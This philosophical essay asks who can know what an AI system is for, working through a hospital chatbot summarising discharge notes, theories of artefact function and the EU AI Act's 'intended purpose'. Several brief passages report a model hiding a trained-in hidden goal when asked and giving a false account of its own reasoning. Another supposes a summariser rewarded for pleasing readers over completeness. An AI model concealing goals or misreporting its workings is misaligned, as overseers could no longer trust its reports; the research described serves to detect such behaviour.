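# Who Knows What an AI System Is For: Designers, Users, the Public and the Word of Developers

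## What there is to know about an AI system, and who needs to know it

An AI system that answers questions, drafts letters or summarises documents is software built around a *model*, a very large collection of numbers that a computer has adjusted over weeks or months until the output was roughly what the makers wanted. Almost a billion people now use such systems, and very few of them could examine one. Their beliefs about a system's purpose, behaviour and workings come mostly from the company that made it, directly or through other people, and the company can confirm only part of what they believe. Philosophers have long worked on related problems, such as what makes an artefact *for* something and when it is reasonable to take another person's word. AI systems make those problems harder because of how they are made.

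### How training differs from writing a program

An old-fashioned pharmacy program might warn a doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient allergic to it. A programmer wrote the rule that compares the drug with the entries in the allergy field and shows a warning if they match. When the warning fails to appear, someone can open the code and find the faulty line, and often somebody still around remembers what that line was meant to do.

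Nobody writes such lines for a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages that replace them. Developers first collect and filter a huge number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, a network of simple processing units works through these examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, called weights or parameters, whenever the output is wrong. A language model mostly learns to predict the next word of a text. Post-training then refines the model with more specialised examples and with reinforcement learning, which gives a positive score to outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, making such outputs more likely. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. Finally,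 they combine the model with other components, such as a chat window, content filters and web access, and release the whole as a system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system.

Developers choose the data, the training objective (the score that training pushes up) and the tests that the model has to pass. The training process determines how the finished model gets from an input to an output, so developers sell a mechanism they did not write. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) admits with unusual bluntness for a developer that the strategies its Claude models acquire in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

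In an example from the same piece, Anthropic's researchers looked inside a model while it added 36 and 59. They found two computations running side by side, one roughly estimating the sum and the other working out the last digit exactly. But when a user asks the model how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one. No engineer had programmed the method or the mistaken account of it, and a user who believed that account would be wrong about how the model works.

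The contrast with ordinary software can be overstated. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) already thought that the best chess computers of the day had grown too complex for their own designers to predict from the program. Still, a person had put each part of those programs there for a reason, which someone else could recover with enough patience. The weights in a trained model are set by training, so no programmer can be asked why a particular weight has the value it does.

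### Four questions that are easy to run together

Someone who wants to understand an AI system may be asking what it is for, what it does, how it does it, or why its makers built it that way. The answers can differ widely, as a harmless case from OpenAI shows. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and did so more with each generation. Nobody had built the models to do this. Any reader could see the habit, but it developed without the sharp drop in a test score or jump in a training metric that usually reveals a fault.

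OpenAI then looked for the reason and, according to Gizmodo, found that one reward signal had scored answers mentioning the creatures higher than otherwise similar answers that did not. The mentions were especially common when users had picked a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot, and they later spread to answers outside that setting. This finding answered the *why* question and so gave OpenAI explanatory knowledge, where before it had known only that its models behaved this way. But the explanation concerns the models' history, and someone could know all about the reward signal without knowing which computations inside the model put a gremlin into a paragraph about software.

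Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies that people switch between to make sense of the same object. In the *physical stance*, we find out what a thing is made of and what state it is in, and apply the laws of nature. In the *design stance*, we ignore how the thing works inside, assume that it has a certain design, and predict that it will behave accordingly. Almost anyone can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. A chess computer's opponent does best with the intentional stance, while an engineer who wants to improve the same computer takes the design stance and a person repairing it takes the physical stance.

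The stances fit the four questions fairly well, though not one to one. "What is it for?" belongs to the design stance, which concerns functions. "How does it do it?" belongs to the physical stance, though for a model the relevant facts are more about weights and the activity they produce than about silicon. "Why did they build it that way?" calls for taking the intentional stance toward the makers, because the answer depends on what they wanted and how they believed they could get it. "What does it do?" can be answered without a stance where someone can watch the system, so the stances matter for cases nobody has watched yet.

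Dennett did not separate the first and last of these. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, point out that his design stance covers two procedures. One assumes only that an object has parts with functions. The other also assumes that some agent designed the object with goals in mind. They cite Dennett's example of a person who buys an old-fashioned iron to use as a doorstop. Someone can say what the iron is for in that house without knowing anything about the manufacturer, and could know all the manufacturer's reasons without learning that the iron now holds a door open.

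The design stance is also less useful for predicting the behaviour of a trained model than that of a clock. On Dennett's 1971 account, a design divides a system into functional parts, and one predicts the behaviour of the whole by assuming that each part performs its task. The makers of a language model intend a function for the whole, but they never assigned tasks to the individual weights. A user can therefore predict from the design stance that pasting in a document and asking for a summary will produce one, but not which facts the summary will leave out. For behaviour outside the design, such as that of an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium, Dennett advises going back to the physical stance, which is mostly impractical for a large model. The remaining options are to test the model, or to treat it as an agent and hope that the comparison holds.

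Much loose talk about AI comes from changing stance without noticing. A forum post, *Making the “stance” explicit*, gives the example of the remark that GPT is "just a text predictor". The remark correctly describes what the training was for, at least for a model that has had only pre-training, but "just" adds the claim that no other kind of explanation is worth looking for. Conversely, the post points out that training that favours high reward does not by itself imply that the resulting model has reward as its goal, or has any goal.

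### Designers, companies, users and everybody else

Which of the four questions matters depends on who is asking. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, distinguish people who create a system, operate it, make decisions based on its output, are affected by those decisions, supply its training data, or audit it. They suggest that developers worry mostly about whether they have built the system correctly, and users about whether it suits their needs.

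A slightly different division is more useful for today's general chatbots, because one company commonly trains the model and another organisation deploys it. *Designers* are the individual people who devise a system and the way others are to use it. The *developer* is the organisation that trains and releases the system. The distinction matters because an engineer may know something that the company does not officially know. A *deployer* is an organisation that applies a developer's system to a task of its own. *Users* operate the system or act on its output. *Third-party evaluators* are outside bodies that test the system or examine the developer's claims about it. The *public* is everyone else, including people who never use the system but are affected by its output. Preece and colleagues put an insurance company's clients in the same community as the staff who operate its software, but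 there is a case for separating them because only the staff see the screen.

Any of these people can come to accept a claim about a system in two ways. *Testimony* is a statement that a speaker offers as true and that others may believe because the speaker said it. *Verification* is establishing the claim with evidence that does not depend on the word of whoever made it. (Software engineers use "verification" more narrowly, for checking that a system is built right.) What one person verifies may reach another as testimony. An evaluator who runs tests on a chatbot verifies something about it, but a hospital manager who reads the evaluator's report is relying on testimony again, though perhaps from someone with less interest in selling the chatbot. In practice people rely mostly on testimony, and often little is available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and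 policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models.

### A hospital, a chatbot and four claims

Suppose a company trains a general chatbot and sells access to it. A hospital buys access and deploys the chatbot to summarise discharge notes, the records that staff write when a patient goes home. Nurses read the summaries when they arrange the patient's further care. One of the patients is allergic to penicillin and has never heard of the chatbot. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) mentions similar real tools for summarising records at Stanford and Penn Medicine and from Epic, which supplies medical records software.

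Suppose that somebody tells the patient four things about the chatbot:

- (a) The company built it as a general assistant.
- (b) In this hospital it is for summarising notes.
- (c) It rarely omits a drug allergy.
- (d) Nothing in it works toward another aim.

Claim (a) is about what people at the company intended. Those who ran the project know this about as well as anyone knows their own plans, and the product's behaviour supports their account, since it will discuss cooking as readily as medicine. Claim (b) is true because of a decision the hospital made, which the company may not know about. Theories of purpose have to explain how a deployer can give a product a narrower purpose than its maker intended, but a nurse doesn't need a theory to know what the hospital has told her to use the chatbot for. Neither claim implies that the chatbot is any good, since a thing can have a purpose and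 serve it badly.

With (c), the subject changes from what people decided to how often something happens, and evidence is much harder to get. An invented fact appears in the summary, so a reader can look for its source. To find an omission, the reader has to go through the whole record, decide what was important enough to include, and check whether it is missing. Omissions also seem to be more common. Lin and colleagues cite one evaluation in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements across 147 AI-written summaries. In another, of GPT-4 summaries from an emergency department, the gap was smaller, with 47% of the summaries omitting something and 42% containing an invention.

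The number of omissions found depends heavily on how reviewers look for them. The 46 omissions come to about one for every three summaries. Lin and colleagues built a detector that learned from older, clinician-written summaries what clinicians tend to include. They ran it on AI summaries of 25 hospital stays and gave two clinicians its ten strongest candidates for each. At least one of the two confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. The studies looked at different systems and kinds of summary, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from giving reviewers a list of things to check. The standard they apply also matters. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing the standard raised the share of AI-written clinical notes with something reportable in them from 27.8% to 96.5%. If a company says its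 system "rarely" leaves things out, nobody can check that claim unless the company also says what it counted.

A drug allergy should be easy for a model to handle, because it is short, often has its own field in the record, and is something hardly anyone would call optional. But *RxEval* (2026), a test of how well models recommend medication, reports 137 answers in which two of Google's Gemini models chose a drug listed in the patient's own allergy field. When the researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, 117 of the 137 errors disappeared. Some might have disappeared on any second attempt, but the likeliest explanation is the researchers' own, that the models failed to use the list because it came early in a long prompt. The models were prescribing rather than summarising, and 137 errors without a total give no error rate. Still, the result suggests that (c) could hold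 for short records and fail for long ones, which a hospital would want to know before relying on the claim.

Claim (d) is harder still to establish, because it is a negative claim about everything inside the model. The "other aim" need not be sinister. If the people who rated outputs during training preferred short, smooth summaries, the model might have come to favour pleasing the reader over being complete. The two aims would usually produce similar summaries, so even a thousand good ones would not show which the model had learned. Asking the chatbot would not settle much either. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked directly. The researchers could find traces of it in the model's internal activity, but they already knew that a goal was there.

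If the patient asks, she will hear all four claims from a nurse, who got them from the hospital. The hospital got (a) and (d) from the company. The company's researchers are better placed than anyone else to investigate (d). Yet the methods Anthropic described in 2025 captured only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short, simple prompts. A person needed a few hours to make sense of the result for a prompt of some tens of words, and discharge notes can run to many pages.

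## What makes something the purpose of a trained system

The hospital's chatbot could have any of three purposes. Much of its training pushed it to predict the next word of a text, the company wanted a general assistant, and the hospital wants summaries of discharge notes. Whether the chatbot has failed can depend on which purpose we judge it by. A nurse who finds that a smooth summary has left out a penicillin allergy will say that the chatbot failed, and relative to the hospital's purpose it did, though the same summary might be excellent as a piece of likely text.

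A purpose in this sense is what philosophers call an artefact's *proper function*, the thing it ought to do and malfunctions if it can't. Most artefacts can do many other things too. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, points out that an electric guitar is good for smashing loudspeakers, and that a musician might rationally use it that way. Smashing is still not what guitars are for, but nobody could learn this by examining a guitar, because it can both make music and smash loudspeakers. Something outside the guitar has to determine which of these is its function. Theories of function disagree about what that is, and so about who can settle what an artefact is for.

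### Intentions, causes and copies

Most people would look first to the designer to find out what something is for. On Karen Neander's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Artifact*, an artefact gets a function as soon as a designer selects it for an effect they believe or hope it will have. The designer therefore decides the function, more or less by definition, and the artefact doesn't need to have worked before. A new kind of can opener is for opening cans even if the first one jams.

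This account seems too generous. De Ridder imagines a mad designer who tries to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. The designer has the right intention, but the result isn't a spacecraft, because one can't be made from matchsticks. A second problem arises when a woman hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe, since she too selects an object for an effect. If her intention counts as much as the shoemaker's, we can no longer distinguish what a shoe is for from what somebody once did with one.

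Robert Cummins's 1975 theory, originally about biology, defines a part's function as what it contributes to a chosen capacity of a larger system, regardless of anyone's intentions. The philosopher Beth Preston applies this idea to artefacts. A plate under a potted plant functions as a saucer, and a stack of plates can function as a weight that presses water out of tofu. Once someone has chosen which capacity to explain, causal facts determine whether such a claim is true, and the designer's opinion has no special authority.

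But a part that contributes nothing has no function in Cummins's sense, so it can't fail at one. The theory also doesn't separate the contributions we care about from the rest. A car's engine moves its passengers and also warms the planet, but a car with a cleaner engine isn't malfunctioning, as Scheele (2006) remarks in *Social Norms in Artefact Use*. Preston therefore uses causal roles only for what she calls system functions, and explains proper functions by history.

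Ruth Millikan's historical account defines an artefact's proper function as the effect for which people reproduced earlier artefacts of its kind. If people kept making floor lamps because earlier ones gave light, then a lamp with broken wiring is still supposed to give light. Because this history of copying determines the function, a manufacturer could be mistaken about what its own product is for.

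A prototype has no ancestors, which is awkward for this view. Millikan answers with the example of a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has shown before. The shade has no history, but the mechanism that produces it does, and the shade derives its function of camouflage from that mechanism. Similarly, human intentions have the evolved function of bringing about what they aim at, so a novel can opener derives its function from its inventor's intention. Preston rejects this appeal to the designer's intentions, and she has a point when she says that people form intentions to make plates only in cultures that already have plates. Without intentions, though, it is hard to say what a new device that doesn't work is for.

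### When everyone uses a thing differently

Scheele argues that if everybody starts using an artefact for something its designer never had in mind, its proper function will soon change, because the new use becomes the accepted one. Since users can overrule the designer in this unusual case, he concludes that the designer's authority depends on their acceptance even in ordinary cases. Designers do have authority over purposes, but society gave it to them. On this view, the community of users ultimately decides what an artefact's proper function is, and the same type of object may have different proper functions in different communities.

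Common use alone doesn't give an object its proper function. People routinely stand on chairs, but Scheele denies that this makes chairs for standing on. A driver whose car won't start can blame the manufacturer, or the mechanic who repaired it last week, while someone who falls off a swivel chair while standing on it can blame nobody else. A proper function therefore needs a stable pattern of use that society also enforces, with rights for those who follow it and obligations for others. This test gives no clear result for chatbots. Many people ask them for medical advice, but whether those people are entitled to blame the company for a bad answer is much less clear than in the driver's case.

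Scheele's claim that a community can change a purpose at least matches the way many people talk. In *Teleology beyond explanation*, Joo, Yousif and Knobe ran four online experiments with a total of 3,136 adults. The 800 people in the first experiment each read about one of four artefacts. In one version, somebody had made metal tubes as drinking straws, but everyone in the town later agreed to use them only as wind chimes. Some participants rated, from 0 to 7, how much they agreed that the tubes *are for* a given purpose, and others rated how much they agreed that the tubes *are the way they are so that* they can serve it.

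The original purpose scored 4.92 on average as an explanation of the object's features, and the new one scored 3.09. The new purpose scored higher as an answer to what the object is for, at 4.36 against 3.88. The second gap is small, and it comes from a follow-up analysis that the researchers had not registered in advance. The original purpose also stayed above the midpoint of 3.5 on that question, so people still tended to accept it after the town's decision. People let a community give an object a new purpose, but they mostly didn't think that purpose explained why the object is the way it is.

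The other three experiments looked only at what makes people accept a new purpose. The second, with 768 people, separated using an object in a new way from agreeing that it should have that use. Each independently raised participants' acceptance of the new purpose. Ratings averaged 4.18 where everybody used the object in the new way and 2.96 where nobody did. They averaged 3.91 where everybody agreed on the new use and 3.22 where nobody did.

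The third experiment, with another 768 people, varied how well the object did its new job. Objects that did it well averaged 3.91 and those that did it badly averaged 2.49, but performance mattered less once the community had adopted the new use. In the fourth, 800 people read about objects such as charcoal crayons that had extra chemicals mixed in by accident. Success at an unfamiliar new task raised ratings from 1.46 to 3.19, but whether the accidental ingredients suited the task made no significant difference. Even the successful objects stayed below the midpoint, so doing a job well does not seem to be enough by itself.

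These are judgements about straws and crayons, and they can't show which philosophical theory is right. Joo and colleagues also accept that "is for" may express two concepts, one tied to original intentions and the other to current practice. In the first experiment, answers to the *is for* question seemed to fall into two clusters, as they would if some people had each concept in mind, but people may also have treated the rating scale as a yes-or-no question. Either way, the results suggest that the hospital can decide what the chatbot is for on its wards without learning why it behaves as it does, and that explaining its behaviour still requires someone to know what happened at the company.

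### The ICE theory

In *The ICE-function theory*, Houkes and Vermaas (2010) combine elements of the intentional, causal-role and evolutionary accounts, and the initials stand for these three. Their basic notion is the *use plan*, a series of actions with an object by which someone can reach a goal. Filling a percolator with water and its filter with ground coffee belong to a use plan for making coffee. As Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, state the theory, a person justifiably ascribes a capacity to an object as its function, relative to a use plan, if and only if three conditions hold:

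- **I (intention).** The person believes that the object has the capacity, and that the plan reaches its goals partly because of it.
- **C (causal role).** The person can justify these beliefs by some account of the object. An engineer might give a scientific explanation, where a new owner cites the packaging.
- **E (evolution).** The person either communicated the plan and testified to these beliefs to others, or received the plan along with testimony that its designer held them.

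Condition C rules out flying as a function of the matchstick spacecraft, since nobody could justify the belief that it can fly. Condition E distinguishes a car's function of carrying people from the noise it makes, because no designer selected the car for its noise and passed on a plan for using it. An object can have several functions under different plans. For example, aspirin relieves pain when taken in an occasional high dose and helps prevent blood clots when taken in a low daily dose.

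For Houkes and Vermaas, designing is primarily constructing and communicating a use plan, and it need not involve making anything. Suppose the hospital's software team writes instructions for pasting in a patient's record, asking for a summary and checking the result. The team has then designed something in this sense, even though it did not train the model. A deployer can in this way give a product a narrower purpose than its developer did.

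In addition to the hospital's decision, the team must be able to justify the belief that the chatbot can summarise these records. If it tested the chatbot only on short records, it has little evidence about long ones, where models seem more likely to overlook an allergy list. One could object that this makes purposes too fragile, since a bad summariser still seems to be *for* summarising. A possible reply is that the theory is about when someone is justified in ascribing a function, and a careless hospital isn't.

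Malfunction causes more trouble. De Ridder describes a phone whose microphone has been removed by a practical joker. Its owner can ascribe the function of making calls to it until he discovers the joke. He then no longer believes that the phone can carry his voice, so condition I fails and the phone has apparently stopped being for making calls. De Ridder therefore changes the condition to require a belief that the object has *or should have* the capacity.

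The repair works well for the phone, because we know what it could do before the joker tampered with it. But a chatbot that drops allergies from long records may never have been able to handle records of that length, so the claim that it "should" include the allergies has to rest on what the company or the hospital told people it could do.

Under the ICE theory, no single party settles what an object's function is. Whoever devises a plan for using the object proposes a function, and evidence about the object can defeat that proposal. Society then decides which plans count as proper use, and typically favours those of recognised designers.

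### A chatbot trained to predict and deployed to answer

A simpler case is a chatbot that learned by predicting text and that a company offers for answering factual questions. As a whole, it is fairly clearly for answering questions, since its designers wanted answers and chose prediction as a way to get them. Similarly, a guide dog's purpose is to guide, even if it was trained with biscuits. The ICE theory gives the same result if the company has good grounds for thinking that the chatbot can answer questions, and so does Scheele's view if users accept that use and society supports it. On Cummins's theory, the chatbot has one role in answering and another in predicting, depending on what one wants to explain.

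The selection account is harder to apply, because it isn't obvious which history counts. Pre-training favoured weights that predicted text well, post-training favoured answers that scored well, and the company presumably kept the models that customers liked. If the history stops at pre-training, the function is prediction. If it includes post-training, some odd functions may count too. In the OpenAI case, the reward signal scored answers with goblins higher, so it seems to have selected for goblins. A selectionist could reply that it selected for playfulness and the goblins were a side effect, but then someone has to say which of the two it selected *for*, and it is tempting to consult the designers' intentions to decide.

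The parts are where philosophers really disagree. Hurshman (2024), in the *Synthese* article *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, denies that the components of opaque networks have functions derived from intentions. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A part of an artefact has a function derived from its designers' intentions only if the designers have suitable beliefs about what the part does.
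2. The working parts of a deep-learning system emerge in training, and engineers do not write them by hand.
3. Because the trained network is opaque, the engineers lack beliefs about the mechanisms at the level of these parts.
4. So the engineers lack the beliefs that the first premise requires.
5. So these parts have no functions derived from the engineers' intentions.

Engineers know what they are doing when they train a model, and the second and third premises are easy to mistake for a denial of this. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the training procedure from the trained network. The procedure is transparent, and students in a first course on machine learning often have to write parts of it, but the network is opaque because nobody can survey all the factors that govern its behaviour.

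The third premise can hold only for what training produced, because engineers do have beliefs about the parts they designed, such as a content filter or the general layout of the network. Even for what training produced, it may not always hold. Anthropic's researchers now have beliefs about the computations that a Claude model uses for addition, but they discovered these computations and did not choose them. In its 2004 wording, which De Ridder quotes, condition E of the ICE theory requires that whoever developed the plan intentionally selected the object for its capacity. If a similar rule holds for parts, learning what a part does after training has produced it does not give it a function.

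*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 paper, argues against the first premise. ("Etiological" functions are those that come from a causal history such as selection.) It proposes that an AI system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it to do something, and that a component has its own function if it does something that contributes to the system's function, even if nobody has any beliefs about the component.

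The paper's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of this, but they did want concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals helped to give them that. According to the paper, forming those structures was therefore the minerals' function. The builders' intention determined the purpose of the concrete, and the minerals' function depended on what their chemistry contributed to that purpose.

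Someone who accepts Hurshman's first premise can agree that the minerals made a causal contribution and still deny that they had a function derived from anyone's intention. The ICE theory already accounts for such contributions. *Engineering, science and biology*, a chapter of Houkes and Vermaas's book on technical functions, distinguishes functions relative to a use plan from functional roles, which an analyst can ascribe from physics and chemistry without any plan. The remaining dispute is whether a part that stops contributing has failed to do something it *ought* to do. The 2026 paper argues that it has, because people intend the whole to do something and that intention also sets a standard for the part.

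The two views agree about every physical fact about the question-answering chatbot. Suppose one of its components makes the most common answer in the training text more likely, and that answer is a popular mistake. Hurshman's argument implies that the component has no function derived from intentions, so it has not failed at one, though the chatbot as a whole has failed. On a selection account that stops at pre-training, the component is working perfectly. On the deployment account, it malfunctions if its usual contribution to the chatbot's answers is to supply correct facts.

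The last description is the most useful for repairing the chatbot, and this is one of the paper's main arguments. Researchers who look inside models mostly want to predict failures and make systems serve present needs, so what a component contributes now matters more to them than what training once favoured. That seems right for repairs, but less clearly right for explaining why the component behaves as it does. The explanation may well lie in training, just as the original purpose explained the metal tubes.

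The deployment account also has two weak points. A component gets its function from the contribution it makes, so a component that contributes nothing seems to have no function and therefore no way to malfunction. Cummins's theory had the same problem. The paper avoids it by referring to a component's "characteristic" contribution. For a model, one might look at what the component does across many other questions, but someone would have to specify how many and what kind.

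The other difficulty comes from the words "design, deploy, or use". If any use will do, a fraudster who gets the chatbot to write scam letters has given it the function of writing them. A component that makes the chatbot refuse would then malfunction relative to that function, which is absurd as a judgement about how the chatbot ought to behave. The account needs some way to tell authorised purposes from others, and Scheele's social enforcement or the ICE theory's proper use could supply one. With that addition, the deployment account seems the better of the two for trained systems, because it allows the parts to have purposes even when engineers are ignorant of them. It also means that, although a company may decide what its chatbot is for, its engineers have no special authority about what the parts are for and have to find out as anyone else would.

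### When the purpose is "general"

It is easier to say what a system is for when it answers factual questions than when people may use it for almost anything. Kroll, in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that people can always understand software at a higher level, partly because someone builds or operates it for a specific purpose. It is less clear that a general assistant has a specific purpose. Fumagalli and Ferrario (2025), in *Leveraging teleological explanation to support general-purpose AI assessment*, observe that when developers present a system as general-purpose, its purpose is sometimes unclear, and that it has become harder to say what counts as functioning well.

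In 2009, Houkes and Vermaas noticed an earlier version of this problem in mobile phones, which were acquiring so many functions that they would count as many things at once, with a role in many definite use plans or clearly in none. But each function still had its own standard, so a phone that couldn't take photographs had a broken camera, however good its calls were. By contrast, the makers of a general chatbot usually supply a text box and some examples, and leave most of the use plans to other people.

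"General assistant" is still a purpose, since a chatbot that answered every request with gibberish would plainly be failing at it. But it gives almost no standard for finer judgements. A two-line summary that omits a penicillin allergy might suit a manager who wants to know why a patient was in hospital, but it would be dangerous for a nurse arranging further care. Nobody can say whether the chatbot malfunctioned until someone specifies which of them the summary was for, and an advertisement that calls the product good at summarising does not settle that.

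Fumagalli and Ferrario propose using *teleological explanation*, which explains a thing by what it is for, to clarify the purposes of such systems, compare systems against those purposes, and guide the design of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. An earlier paper, *A Teleological Approach to Information Systems Design* (Fumagalli, Ferrario and Guizzardi, 2024), suggests why more than one party has to take part. It notes that the functions of information systems are often obscure to designers as well as users, and that it is often difficult to prove that a system works incorrectly. It recommends considering the producer, the system, the consumer and the purpose together. In the hospital, that would mean testing the chatbot on the hospital's own long records against what its nurses need. A high score on summarising news articles would be weak evidence that it meets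 those needs. The proposal is sensible, but it moves much of the work of defining a purpose from the developer to the deployer, who may have fewer people able to do it.

### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act has to assign purposes too, because many of its duties depend on them. Article 3(12) defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The *provider* is roughly the developer, or whoever else has a system built and puts it on the market under its own name. The definition then says where to look for the intention: in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation. (The duty to publish some of this information is a separate matter.)

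This definition resembles the designer's-intention theory, except that it relies on what the provider has put in writing or said to customers. A claim in a sales brochure therefore counts even if the engineers never believed it, while a private plan does not. The definition doesn't require the system to be any good at its stated purpose, so it lacks the ICE theory's condition C, although other parts of the Act require high-risk systems to be accurate and tested. Users also can't change the intended purpose just by all using the system for something else, as they can on Scheele's view. The Act covers some of these other uses as "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

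The Act treats general-purpose systems differently. Article 3(66) describes them as systems built on a general-purpose model that have the *capability* to serve a variety of purposes. This is closer to Cummins's view than to Neander's because it depends on what the system can do, and it leaves the particular purposes to be specified later.

Article 25 covers some of the cases in which a deployer fills them in. If a deployer changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the change makes it high-risk, the Act treats the deployer as the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's obligations. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that particular system. For example, if an EU hospital had used a general chatbot to draft letters and then set it to rank emergency patients by urgency, the hospital would very probably become the provider, because the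 Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. This would happen even though the hospital had no more insight into the model's weights than before. Using the chatbot to suggest canteen menus instead would not have this effect.

The original company normally still has to cooperate with the new provider, hand over the necessary information and give whatever technical access one could reasonably expect. But this duty does not apply if the company has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignores such a ban in the terms of use can therefore be answerable for the purpose it chose, without the right under Article 25 to the documents that would help it judge whether the chatbot can serve that purpose.

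## Why users take designers' word for what an artefact is for

A nurse who is new to the ward learns what the chatbot is for because somebody tells her and she believes them, not by working it out from a theory of function or the AI Act. People learn what most of their possessions are for in much the same way, and they can seldom say how those things work. If this is a reasonable way to learn what cars and corkscrews are for, it may be reasonable for chatbots too, depending on why it works for cars.

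### How a designer's plan reaches a user

Wybo Houkes (2006), in *Knowledge of artefact functions*, distinguishes an artefact's possible functions (what it can be good for) from its proper function (what it is for). Users know its possible functions mainly by knowing how to use it. They know its proper function mainly because other people have told them, and that testimony rests on a social division of labour in working out rational ways to use things.

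*Designing is the Construction of Use Plans* (Houkes, 2008) describes a division of labour in which professional designers work out use plans for goals such as getting to work, and often have to describe a new object and a way to manufacture it as well. When designers communicate a plan, they also vouch for it, so the user can adopt it without repeating the reasoning behind it. Most people, if asked why they think a new car will get them to work, would probably answer that somebody designed it for that.

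*Developing Plans of Use* (Vermaas and Houkes, 2003) gives the example of John, who wants to dry his hair with a blow-dryer. He believes that a certain plan for using the dryer will give him dry hair, that there is electricity, and that he has the necessary skill. He carries out the plan, compares the result with what he wanted, and decides whether to carry on, give up or use a towel instead. He does not need to think about functions or know anything about heating elements, but he does need to believe that the plan will work. When the dryer is new, he has little basis for that belief except the designer's word, until he can check by touching his hair a few minutes later.

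Because designers vouch for their plans, they also tell users how they *ought* to use a thing. Someone who learns what a blow-dryer is for learns that the manufacturer stands behind some uses and not others, which is why it makes sense to call a use "improper". Plain facts about the dryer, such as its weight, give no such guidance.

Vermaas and Houkes call a use *proper* if it follows the designed plan, and *rational* if it meets the standards of practical reasoning, for instance that the user believes the means suit the goal. Running a blow-dryer to soothe a baby with its noise is improper but rational, and one of the two philosophers reports that it works. Drying one's hair with it in the shower is neither proper nor rational, and they suggest that warranty clauses about improper use are mainly for cases like that. Proper use can also be a bad idea, if the plan is less safe or effective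 than its designers think. Users can only hope that it isn't, including a hospital that follows the company's instructions exactly.

Designers have obligations of their own. Houkes imagines a driver who trades in her car for one that is identical except for a catalytic converter, then keeps using leaded fuel. The fuel clogs the converter and the car runs badly. The dealer can fault her for using the car incorrectly only if she had some way of knowing that it needed unleaded fuel.

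Hardly anyone reads manuals, which is an obvious objection to this picture. Houkes replies that designers can also communicate a plan through advertisements that show people using a new feature, or through the shape of the product itself, since everyone has learned that buttons are for pushing. A chatbot's text box is a similar cue but a poor one, because a nurse can see that she should type something but not which requests the system handles well. Vermaas and Houkes thought that their analysis suited software less well than consumer products. They suggested that software designers may concentrate on describing something that performs certain functions, and much less on plans for using it.

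### Finding out without being told

People can also find out what a thing is for by trying it. Morton (2006) begins *Finding the corkscrew*, a commentary on Houkes's 2006 article, by suspecting that Houkes has made something ordinary look special. We learn that an object is a corkscrew by reading the label, asking in the shop, or trying everything in the drawer until something grips the cork. Practical reasoning about how to fill one's glass seems to come afterwards.

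Morton tests that suspicion with a story about a weekend guest in a cabin whose owner is obsessed with modern design. Nothing in the cabin looks like what it is, nothing has a label, and there is nobody to ask. By Sunday evening the guest has managed to cook, wash and sleep, but only after swallowing some horrible substances and spending a miserable first night because the bed looked like a freezer. The guest could also have reasoned from the other objects in the cabin. There is little point in inventing another mediocre bottle opener, so if two objects seem to have the same function, the guest has probably misidentified one of them.

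So testimony isn't strictly necessary. But on Monday the owner arrives and explains that what the guest took for a bad corkscrew is a dental floss holder, and that the pair of toothbrushes is the corkscrew. Over the weekend the guest had learned what many of the objects could do, but couldn't tell a bad corkscrew from a good floss holder until the owner explained. The story therefore supports Houkes on proper functions, and Morton mostly agrees with him, with two small reservations. First, someone outside a society could in principle acquire the necessary background, as an archaeologist tries to. Second, people can know what things are for without accepting the rules about their use, as gangsters do with guns and hackers do with computers. Both points seem right, but neither gives ordinary users a practical alternative to being told.

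A general chatbot is harder to figure out than the cabin. Morton notes that reasoning from the pattern of other objects works badly for aesthetic purposes, because almost anything can make an interesting noise. Similarly, a chatbot will produce passable text for almost any request. A nurse who experiments with one will find that it writes summaries, menus and advice on drug doses, but will learn very little about which of these anyone will vouch for.

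### What makers know because they made the thing

Taking designers' word for what an artefact is for makes sense only if designers know. According to an old idea, makers know their products in a way nobody else can. Luciano Floridi's *A defence of constructionism* (2011) contrasts this "maker's knowledge" tradition with a "user's knowledge" tradition that goes back to Plato. In Floridi's version, people know something when they can build it, or at least reproduce, simulate or model it, and can fit what they learn into the correct network of relations that account for it.

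Amie Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, has a narrower argument about kinds of artefact. With cups as the example, it goes roughly like this:

1. A thing is a cup only if it is the product of somebody's largely successful intention to make a cup.
2. To have that intention, the maker needs a substantive idea of what a cup is, which fixes what would count as success.
3. The intention is largely successful only if the thing ends up with most of the features in that idea, as a result of the maker's work.
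4. So wherever there is a cup, its maker's idea of a cup was largely right.
5. So makers cannot be massively wrong about the nature of the kinds they make, though everybody else can be.

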